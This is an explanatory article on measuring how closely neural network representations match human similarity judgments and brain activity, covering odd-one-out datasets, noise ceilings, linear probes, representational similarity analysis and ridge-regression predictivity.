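# Measuring how closely neural networks match human similarity judgments and brain activity

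## What does it mean for a network to share human similarity?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to it and passes on the result, a single number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs on some measure. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations for that input, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The lists for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a wolf may be nearly the same or very different.

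People also find some things more alike than others. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems agree on which inputs are alike. For people and machines, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines it as how closely a model's internal representations match those of humans for the same set of stimuli. Researchers can read a layer's activations directly, but they have to infer human representations from what people say and from recordings of their brains.

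In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, the aim of building systems that act in accordance with human values. Representational alignment doesn't imply shared values. An image classifier could group animals exactly as people do and have no goals at all, and two people can judge similarity the same way but hold different values. Representational alignment doesn't imply matching behaviour either, because later stages of processing can use the same representation differently. Systems can also produce the same outputs from different representations. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that sort a list in different ways but return the same result. The survey suggests that human-like representations might be a better starting point for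 work on value alignment, but presents this only as a possibility to explore.

### Measuring likeness inside a network

A representation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. By the usual measure, two inputs are alike when their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of two representations x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

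where x · y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a layer had only two units, and its representations were (3, 4) for a dog, (4, 3) for a wolf and (4, −3) for a ladder. All three vectors have length 5. For the dog and the wolf, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. The same calculation gives 0 for the dog and the ladder, and 0.28 for the wolf and the ladder. Length doesn't affect the result, so doubling both of the dog's numbers would change nothing. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared a wide range of vision networks with human judgments in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). They used the cosine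 instead of the dot product x · y because it nearly always agreed with people as well or better.

Repeating this for every pair in a set of images gives a table of similarities, which describes how the layer arranges the whole set. Researchers call this arrangement the layer's geometry, and it can be quite structured. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites reports of days and months lying on circles and of categories forming orderly hierarchies, though it describes the evidence for the field's broader hypotheses as suggestive and partial. Each layer has its own representation of an image, so any claim about a network's sense of similarity is a claim about one of its layers.

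### Why likeness governs generalisation

How a network arranges concepts by similarity matters because it determines which other concepts are affected when the network learns about one. Geoffrey Hinton's paper *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes this effect in networks that represent each concept by a pattern of activity across many units. Changing the weights to record a fact about one concept also changes what the network has stored about every other concept with a similar pattern. In an example from the course notes *Advantages of Distributed Representations*, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for apes is close to its pattern for chimpanzees, it will also answer that apes like onions.

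An output unit that reads from a fixed layer computes w · x, where w is its list of weights and x is the layer's representation of the input. Teaching the unit that dogs have some property changes w to w + ηd, where d is the dog's representation and η is a small number. The output for the wolf then changes by η times the dot product of the dog's and the wolf's representations. With the numbers above, the output rises by 25η for the dog, by 24η for the wolf and not at all for the ladder, even though training included no pictures of wolves. When all the representations have the same length, the ratio of the wolf's change to the dog's equals the cosine similarity of their representations. In a full network, training also changes the representations, so the rule is only approximate.

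People appear to generalise in a comparable way, and the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that this follows a universal law. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) states that generalisation from one item to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The distance comes from multidimensional scaling, which uses human similarity data to position items so that similar ones lie close together. Shepard's explanation is that a person who learns that one item has some consequence (that one mushroom is poisonous, say) assumes that it belongs to a region of items with the same consequence, without knowing the region's size, shape or position. Most of the possible regions include the item's near neighbours, but few extend to distant items.

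Most tests of the law used simple stimuli such as colours, shapes and speech sounds. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested it on photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They already had 214,200 ratings of how similar the pictures in a pair were. They then asked 2,406 new participants how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so technical knowledge would not help. The exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. The answers about enzymes correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. So similarity is a good guide to how people extend a fact from one animal to another, but a much weaker one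 for vegetables. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, since each pair had only about nine ratings.

Researchers have long disputed whether distances in a space can capture human similarity at all. Amos Tversky pointed out in 1977 that people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, but distances and cosines are the same in both directions. Marjieh and colleagues combined the two directions into one number before fitting their curves, so their result doesn't help resolve this dispute.

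When a network arranges its representations differently from people, it will also generalise differently. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that ViT-B, a widely used image classifier, represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. If the network's only example of "animal" is a picture of a lizard, it is liable to label some plants as animals too.

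The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a general objection to neural networks on the need for shared similarity. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) argued that to learn our skills from examples, "a network must respond to the same similarities human beings do". But any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so a set of examples never settles what counts as another case of the same type. When a network makes an unexpected association, its designer may say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the type all along. Dreyfus (1992) imagined a system that classed mirror images of an object as different but all things with any red on them as similar, which people would simply call stupid. On the 2002 account, human beings generalise in similar ways because of their bodies. They share a brain architecture,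 they encounter the same sorts of things early and often (whatever is within reach, for instance), and the same sorts of outcome satisfy them. An earlier essay with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus and Dreyfus, had suggested that a network might even need the size, architecture and initial wiring of the human brain.

There are two claims here. The first is conceptual, that learning from examples yields human-like skill only if the learner has a human-like sense of similarity, and the arithmetic above gives it some support. The second is a prediction by Dreyfus, who thought the odds were "overwhelming" against a disembodied network picking out the similarities that people do. We can test this prediction because today's networks have learned from enormous numbers of pictures and sentences without having bodies, and we can measure the similarities they pick out.

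### The networks

Four families of network recur in this research. They differ mainly in their training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve.

Supervised classifiers learn from labelled pictures. The standard source is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and its main challenge is to sort them into a thousand categories. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces modern interest in these networks to 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on that challenge. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to find local patterns. Many newer networks, such as ViT-B, are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer.

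Self-supervised networks train without labels. Contrastive ones, such as SimCLR, use two altered copies of the same photograph, perhaps cropped and recoloured. Training makes the representations of the two copies more similar to each other and less similar to those of other photographs. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same photograph, and makes no comparison with other photographs.

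Image-text networks learn from pictures paired with captions. The best known, CLIP, has one part for images and another for text, and training moves each picture's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Language models, the last family, learn from text, usually by predicting the next word. A language model's representation of a sentence is the set of activations in some layer as the model processes the sentence.

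None of these objectives includes human similarity judgments, so if a network's similarities match ours, that is a by-product of learning something else. A classifier has to tell lizards from ferns and from dogs, and it can do both perfectly whether it represents lizards as more like ferns or more like dogs. CLIP comes closest to human guidance because people wrote the captions it learns from, but they weren't asked to judge similarity.

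### Judgments and brain recordings

Human judgments are a more direct measure of perceived similarity than brain activity. Participants rate how similar pairs of pictures are, arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, or pick the odd one out of three. Their choices show which things people find alike, but not the processing that led to those choices.

Brain recordings give access to the earlier stages. For vision, researchers usually compare neural networks with the ventral stream, a chain of areas that supports object recognition and runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Many cells in V1 respond to bars at a particular orientation and location, while cells further along respond to more complex features over larger parts of the scene. Convolutional networks share this design because their inventors copied it from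 early findings about V1. Lindsay argues that the shared design is therefore not evidence of a deeper similarity, and that the interesting matches are the ones nobody built in. For language, researchers compare neural networks with the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. These changes unfold over several seconds, and fMRI measures them in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. Electrodes inside the brain record the firing of single neurons or small groups of neurons, and vision researchers use them mostly in macaque monkeys. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside it. Both follow activity by the millisecond but locate it only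 roughly. All of these methods are imperfect, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their survey that indirect measures such as fMRI and EEG can distort or exaggerate features relative to the information available to the brain.

To compare a network with brain recordings, researchers either correlate the two systems' tables of pairwise dissimilarities or test how well a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the brain's responses.

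### Noise ceilings

No network can score perfectly on either measure, because human data vary. Nearly everyone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra picks the candelabra as the odd one out, but people disagree when shown a knife, a table and a candelabra. A network gives one answer for each set of three, so if 15 out of 25 people choose the table, it can agree with at most 60% of them, by also choosing the table. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, given this variability.

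For the most widely used set of odd-one-out choices, Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of three images. They used the amount of disagreement to estimate a ceiling, the highest share of choices a network could be expected to match, of 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point. Guessing would match 33.3%, so a network that agrees with people half the time is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

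Different ceilings can measure different things. In a 2024 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested networks that they had tuned towards human judgments. On one set of questions, the networks scored up to 68.56%, above the human figure of 61.92%, but this does not mean that they were more human than people. The human figure measured how well individuals agreed with one another, while the networks' score measured agreement with the majority answer, which is easier to match than any one person's choice.

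Brain data need the same allowance, since a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers estimate the repeatable part of the response by showing the picture repeatedly or by measuring how well different people's recordings agree. If 60% of the variation in a neuron's responses is repeatable and a model accounts for 50% of the total variation, the model has captured five sixths of the repeatable variation.

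## How are human similarity judgments collected and compared with a network?

Rating pairs, arranging pictures and picking the odd one out each assume something different about what people can report.

### Three tasks and their assumptions

In a rating task, people see two pictures and rate how similar they are, for example from 1 to 10. This assumes that people can put a number on similarity and that one person's 7 means the same as another's. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with people on the similarity of words, says researchers have turned to choices among three items partly because people use rating scales differently.

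In the multi-arrangement task, people arrange pictures on a screen so that more similar pictures are closer together. The task is efficient, since one arrangement of 20 pictures yields 190 distances, but it assumes that similarities can be represented in two dimensions. Someone who finds four objects equally dissimilar can't show this, because at most three points on a flat screen can all be the same distance apart. Researchers usually address this by having each person arrange several different subsets of the pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two multi-arrangement datasets in their 2022 comparison of vision networks, one with 118 pictures and one with 144, each with 20 participants.

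In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one least like the other two, which is equivalent to choosing the most similar pair. There are only three possible answers and no scale to interpret. In a common variant, one item is a fixed reference and people choose which of the others is most like it. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) argue for leaving out the reference. They speculate that a person who sees a reference may compare the candidates only on its most prominent feature, whereas few single features are relevant to all three pairs in a triplet.

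A single odd-one-out choice carries little information, so the task needs a great many of them. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) notes that researchers can break a choice down into separate comparisons of pairs only if each comparison is independent of the context in which people make it.

### The THINGS choices

The largest set of odd-one-out choices uses THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The kinds come from concrete nouns in American English. The similarity data use one photograph of each kind, which gives 1.06 billion possible triplets. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) reported choices for 1,450,119 random triplets, about 0.13% of the total. The version that Hebart and colleagues published in 2020 had 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. *THINGS-data, a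 multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) expanded the set to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, who earned ten cents for every 20 choices. They saw three unlabeled photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out, typically in under three seconds. The instructions told them to focus on the object but didn't say what should make it the odd one out. (*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version in which people are told to judge by appearance, concept or shared setting.) Hebart and colleagues discarded about 15% of the choices because they came from workers who answered too fast, clicked too repetitively or gave inconsistent ages.

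On average, each pair of objects appeared together about eight times. That is enough for a rough estimate of the pair's similarity by counting. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, use

s = (c + 1) / (m + 2)

where m is the number of triplets that contained the pair and c the number in which people kept the two together. The added constants pull estimates from small samples towards one half. A pair that people kept together in six triplets out of eight gets 7/10, or 0.7.

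Random sampling also limits the data, because three objects drawn from 1,854 seldom include two that are closely related. People's choices therefore mainly reflect broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*). A network could match human choices on THINGS well and still arrange kinds of bird quite differently from people. The judgments also come from a particular population, and the VICE paper notes that a chef might sort foods differently from everyone else.

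### Scoring a network

To score a network on a triplet, researchers pass the three photographs through it, take the representation of each from one layer, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. The network's odd one out is the photograph that is not in the most similar pair. In the earlier example, the cosines were 0.96 for dog and wolf, 0.28 for wolf and ladder, and 0 for dog and ladder, so the ladder is the odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets in which its odd one out matches the human choice.

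Muttenthaler and colleagues call this zero-shot accuracy because the method fits nothing to human data except, in some cases, the choice of layer. For standard ImageNet classifiers, they computed the score at each of the last two layers and reported the better one, which gives those networks a slight advantage.

A network's score also depends on whether it has to match individual answers or the majority answer. In THINGS, nearly every triplet has one answer from one person, and no model can match them all. *Cat, Rat, Meow* uses 2,555 word triplets with at least 17 judgments each and compares language models with the majority choice. A perfect model would score 100% there but only about two thirds on THINGS, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

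### From similarities to probabilities

Accuracy treats a near tie the same as an obvious answer. To use the sizes of the similarities as well, researchers convert them into probabilities with a function called the softmax. For items a, b and c, the probability that a person keeps a and b together, and so picks c as the odd one out, is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

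where S_ab is the similarity of a and b, and T, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the choice.

Suppose the three similarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 2.23, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 5.22. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, which are close to chance. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents become 8, 5 and 3, and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The order is the same at both temperatures, so temperature greatly affects how confident the predictions are but doesn't affect their accuracy.

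Cosines need a low temperature because they can't exceed 1. Even if two pictures had identical representations and the third had the exact opposite, a temperature of 1 would give the obvious answer a probability of only 0.79. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by using dot products, which can grow without limit, so that their model could represent pairs that people almost always group together. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, adjusted the temperature for a different purpose, to make choices drawn at random from a model's probabilities as variable as people's choices.

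### Fitting a linear probe

A network may contain the information that people use but give it the wrong weight. It might represent whether something is alive, for instance, but let the colour of the background count for more. A linear probe tests for this by multiplying every representation by the same matrix W before the comparison:

S_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)

If only the diagonal entries of W can be nonzero, the probe scales individual features up or down. A full matrix can also combine them. For a layer of 768 units, a full matrix has 589,824 entries.

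Researchers choose W to minimise a loss, computed over n human choices:

L(W) = −(1/n) Σ log p(human choice) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is large when the model gives low probabilities to what people chose. In the example at a temperature of 1, keeping the most similar pair together would add 0.85 to the sum, and keeping the least similar pair together would add 1.35. The second term, the regularisation, is the sum of the squared entries of W multiplied by a constant λ. It discourages large entries, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on choices left out of the fitting.

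This penalty pulls W towards zero, which is a strange default because a matrix of zeros erases everything the network has learned. Avitan and Golan found that a strong penalty of this kind can push accuracy below the zero-shot level. They instead penalised ‖W − γI‖², where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every representation unchanged, and γ is the scale that best fits W. As this penalty grows, the similarities return to the network's original ones, apart from their scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues had compared the two penalties in 2023 on a version of CLIP. After the transformation, 73.7% of the pictures in ImageNet's validation set kept the same nearest neighbour when the penalty pulled towards the identity, compared with 12.2% when it pulled towards zero.

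A probe needs to be tested on objects that weren't used to fit it. Each THINGS photograph occurs in thousands of triplets, and a matrix with over half a million entries can be adjusted to place many individual photographs where people would put them. If the same photographs appeared in the test triplets, even in new combinations, a high score might only mean that the probe had learned their positions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects into two sets with none in common, and used triplets from one set to fit the probe and triplets from the other to test it. With an even split, three quarters of random triplets contain objects from both sets and can't be used for either purpose.

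A high score after probing means that simple reweighting and mixing can recover human-like similarities from the network, but the network's own similarities may not be human-like. Avitan and Golan show that a high score may not even identify the right network.

### Why published ceilings differ

The 67.22% figure is one of several published estimates of the best possible score on THINGS. Most come from showing the same triplet to many people, finding the share who gave the most common answer, and averaging this share over triplets. Zheng and colleagues also started from 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each. They kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after quality checks and got 67.3%.

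In 2023 Hebart and colleagues gave three estimates, each from a set of 1,000 triplets: 68.91% for the original set and 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer ones. Each estimate is uncertain by about one percentage point, so chance could explain most of the differences between them. A change in the rules for excluding participants may also have contributed.

They also point out that the method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it always counts whichever answer was most common in the sample. If people had no preference in a triplet and guessed, the true ceiling would be 33.3%, but the most common answer among 25 guesses would usually account for over 40% of them. To avoid this, Avitan and Golan used answers from 30 people for each of 1,000 triplets and compared one person's answer with the majority vote of the other 29. Repeating this for every person and triplet gave a ceiling of 67.8%.

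These differences in the ceiling hardly matter for most networks. A network that agrees with people half the time has covered 49% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling if the ceiling is 67.22%, and 47% if it is 68.91%. The differences matter more for networks near the ceiling, where a point or two is much of the remaining gap. The ceiling also depends on the items being compared. For 2,372 adjectives, the VICE paper estimates a ceiling of only 60.7%.

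All these figures assume a model that gives everyone the same answer. Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 triplets apart, and estimated a within-person ceiling of 86.34%. This is an upper bound, because some participants may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between this ceiling and the usual one suggests that much of the apparent noise is stable disagreement between people, which a model of each individual could in principle predict.

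### Recovering dimensions from the choices

Zheng and colleagues estimated the objects' similarities from the human choices alone, without a network, using SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). SPoSE starts by giving each of the 1,854 objects a list of 90 random numbers. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the softmax turns similarities into choice probabilities. Training then adjusts the numbers to make the human choices as probable as possible. No number may be negative, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers.

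The constraints make the result easier to interpret. Without negative numbers, dimensions can only add to the similarity of two objects and never cancel each other out. The penalty drives most entries to or near zero, so each object has only a few properties. Of the 90 dimensions, 49 remained, and a typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. People could name the dimensions consistently, and these included being an animal, food, a tool or made of metal, and having a coarse pattern.

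SPoSE matched 63.7% of choices in new triplets, about 90% of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 67.3%. Zheng and colleagues also tested existing representations derived from text, the best of which reached 49.3%. When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the 4.70 million choices, the number of dimensions rose to 66 but accuracy did not improve (64.1%, against 64.6% for the smaller dataset). The extra data did produce finer distinctions. For example, a dimension that had mixed plants with the colour green split in two, and one for desserts appeared where there had been only food. The new version also agreed better with seven of eight separate datasets of similarity ratings within categories such as animals and vehicles.

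Some parts of SPoSE are arbitrary, including the threshold for discarding a dimension. VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings) replaces each number with a bell curve whose spread represents the uncertainty in that value. Its starting assumption, set before any choices are used, is that values come from a mixture of a narrow peak at zero, for properties an object lacks, and a wide spread, for those it has. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values reliably above zero.

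With all the training data, VICE was no more accurate than SPoSE, at 63.8%, but it needed fewer dimensions (an average of 44, compared with 52) and found more consistent dimensions when Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained it. VICE was more accurate with small samples. With 5% of the training data, it did much better than SPoSE, which did little better than guessing.

Neither method can score a new image, because both learn a separate list of numbers for each object in the training triplets. They describe how people see these 1,854 pictures but, unlike a network, give no way to compute that description from the pixels. To handle new images, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* predicts their 66 dimensions from CLIP's features. These predictions depend on a network, so they are not an independent standard for judging networks.

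### Tversky's objection

Cosines, probes, SPoSE and VICE all give each item a fixed position and each pair a single similarity that is the same in both directions. But Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. For example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

The odd-one-out task can't reveal asymmetry, because participants never judge separately whether a is like b and whether b is like a. A high score on THINGS therefore doesn't answer that half of the objection. The task can show the effects of context, though, because the third item in a triplet is a context for comparing the other two. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato and a carton of milk. Next to a table, the two probably belong together as food. Next to wine, the milk may go with the wine instead, since both are drinks.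 In a triplet of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could pair with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

In the softmax model, a third item can be a better match for one of the other two, but it can't change how similar those two are to each other. SPoSE, which gives each item a fixed position, still closes about nine tenths of the gap between chance accuracy and the ceiling. The context effects Tversky described therefore seem to make only a modest difference for random triplets, perhaps because broad categories decide so many of them. Triplets chosen to bring out these effects, like the ones with the tomato, could give a very different result.

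The psychologist Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that a geometric model can fit human judgments very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions, according to the summary in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). The items keep the same coordinates, and context stretches or shrinks the space along each dimension.

Suppose pictures have two features, animal and vehicle, with values (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for a horse pulling a cart. The dot product is 0.6 for the dog and the horse-cart, 0.8 for the canoe and the horse-cart, and 0 for the dog and the canoe. The canoe and the horse-cart are the most similar pair, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context doubles the weight of the animal feature, the dot product for the dog and the horse-cart rises to 1.2, and the canoe becomes the odd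 one out. Weighting the features accounts for context but not for asymmetry, because the weighted similarity is still the same in both directions.

### Making a network's similarity depend on context

Born and colleagues built this idea into vision networks. Their data came from an earlier experiment by Brett Roads and Bradley Love, in which people saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues made six triplets from each trial, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, which counts as the odd one out. The query serves as the context. They trained on about a million trials and tested on 125,710 others.

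The model first applies one fixed linear transformation to every picture's representation, much like a probe, and rescales the result to length 1. A further layer, also linear, turns the representation of the context picture c into a matrix A_c, which sets the weights:

S_ij|c = x_i · (A_c x_j)

If A_c were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine. Other matrices give some directions more weight. In one of the paper's examples, with a dog, a canoe and a horse-cart, the model without context picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, people and the context-sensitive model both pick the canoe. The context-sensitive model is more flexible than people are in Nosofsky's account, because it can reweight any direction in the space, while human attention seems to work along a limited set of dimensions.

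The experiment used a supervised vision transformer (ViT), an image-text network called SigLIP, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. It also used versions of all three that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already tuned towards human judgments. The table gives the percentage of test triplets in which each model picked the rejected picture.

| Network | Unmodified | Fixed transformation only | With context |
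|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-tuned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-tuned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-tuned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context raised scores by 6.7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. The gains of up to 15% given in the paper's abstract are relative to the earlier score. The three human-tuned networks ended up within two points of one another. The original ViT scored far lower even with context, so sensitivity to context does not make up for a poor starting arrangement.

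The gains are large and consistent, but they are hard to interpret because of how Born and colleagues built the triplets. People in the original experiment said only that each of the two chosen pictures was like the query. They never compared the two with each other. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two are also more like each other than like the rejected picture. Also, since the correct answer is always a picture that someone passed over as a match for the query, a model could score well just by picking the picture least like the query, without changing how it relates the other two. The models without context in the comparison are not given the query, so the results don't show whether the gains come from this shortcut or from the kind of reweighting that Nosofsky proposed.

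## How is a network compared with brain activity?

A layer of a network might have 4,096 units, while an fMRI scan of IT cortex might cover 316 voxels, the small blocks of tissue in which a scanner measures activity. No unit corresponds to a particular voxel, so researchers can't compare the two sets of activity values entry by entry. The same problem arises between two brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that neurons can't be matched one to one between individuals, because individuals have different numbers of neurons.

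The two usual methods, comparing tables of dissimilarities and predicting responses from a weighted sum of activations, don't need such a match.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables as a way to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. The method, RSA for short, has three steps. Researchers first present the same images to the network and to a person or animal, and collect the list of numbers that each image produces in one layer and in one brain area. Then, within each system, they compute how dissimilar the lists are for every pair of images, usually as one minus their correlation:

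D_ij = 1 − corr(x_i, x_j)

This gives each system a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, with one row and one column per image. Finally, they correlate the two matrices over all the pairs:

RSA score = corr(D_network, D_brain)

Suppose the images show a dog, a wolf, a ladder and a chair, which make six pairs.

| Pair | Network dissimilarity | Brain dissimilarity | Network rank | Brain rank |
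|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| ladder, chair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| wolf, chair | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| dog, chair | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| dog, ladder | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| wolf, ladder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation for the last step, because it depends only on the ranks and so doesn't assume that network and brain dissimilarities are on the same scale. With no ties, it equals

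ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and m is the number of pairs. Four pairs differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and the score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

Four images are far too few for a real study. The six pairs aren't independent, since each image appears in three of them, so researchers test an RSA score by shuffling the image labels of one matrix and counting how often the shuffled version scores at least as high. Four labels have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect score would occur by chance at least one time in 24.

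Noise in the recordings also distorts the matrix. If two pictures barely affect a brain area, their recorded patterns are mostly noise and hardly correlate, so one minus the correlation comes out near 1. The pictures look very different even though the area doesn't distinguish them at all. Ordinary distances have another problem, which is that random errors push patterns apart and make distances too large on average. If each picture appeared in two separate runs, researchers can correct this by replacing the squared distance between pictures a and b with

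d_ab = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

where the subscripts stand for the runs. The errors in the two runs are independent and cancel out on average. When the area responds identically to both pictures, the estimate averages zero, which means that individual estimates are sometimes negative.

RSA calculates dissimilarities only within each system, so it can compare recordings that have no units in common. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses the same 24 object conditions to build dissimilarity matrices for fMRI patterns in brain areas, EEG signals at particular moments and the layers of a convolutional network.

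In the first major application, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues compared monkey and human brain responses to 92 pictures of isolated objects. The monkey data came from electrodes that recorded 674 cells, one at a time, in the IT cortex of two animals. The human data came from fMRI of four people, using the 316 IT voxels in each that responded most strongly to pictures. Over the 4,186 pairs of images, the human and monkey matrices correlated at 0.49, even though the analysis did not fit one to the other and the two recording methods measure very different things.

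In both species, the images fell into animate and inanimate clusters, and faces and bodies formed their own groups within the animate cluster. The matrices also correlated within the animate images (0.51) and, more weakly, within the inanimate ones (0.20), so these categories didn't account for the whole match. There was no reliable correlation for 12 human faces, but a set that small gives little power to find one. The species agreed least on an eggplant and the back of a human head, which were also the only two pictures that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

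The clusters seem to arise late in the ventral stream. In human IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate object were more dissimilar than other pairs by 36 percentile points on average, compared with at most 7 in early visual cortex. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also tested computer models of the time, including a V1 model and HMAX (a hand-designed model of later visual areas), but none reproduced the clusters.

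### Linear predictivity

The other approach fits a separate formula to each voxel or recording site. The first step is to choose a layer of the network. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) use only the training images to choose the layer that best predicts each brain area on average across participants. Choosing it on the test images would inflate the score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance.

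For each site, researchers then predict the response to image x as a weighted sum of the layer's activations z(x):

ŷ(x) = w · z(x) + b

The weights w and the constant b are the values that minimise

Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + α‖w‖²

where y(x) is the measured response and the sum runs over the training images. This is ridge regression. The second term is the same kind of penalty as in the linear probe, with α setting its strength. It matters here because a layer usually has more units than the experiment has images, so without it some set of weights would almost always reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included.

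The last step is to predict responses to images left out of the fitting, correlate the predictions with the measured responses, and divide by the noise ceiling c:

score = corr(y, ŷ) / c

If the correlation is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.82, the score is 0.55/0.82, or 0.67. Some studies instead report the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. The same result would then be 45% of the explainable variance, so readers need to know which measure each study used before comparing scores.

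Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) established this method for deep networks in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They implanted arrays of electrodes in two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while the animals viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed computer-rendered objects from eight categories, such as cars, faces and tables, on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle.

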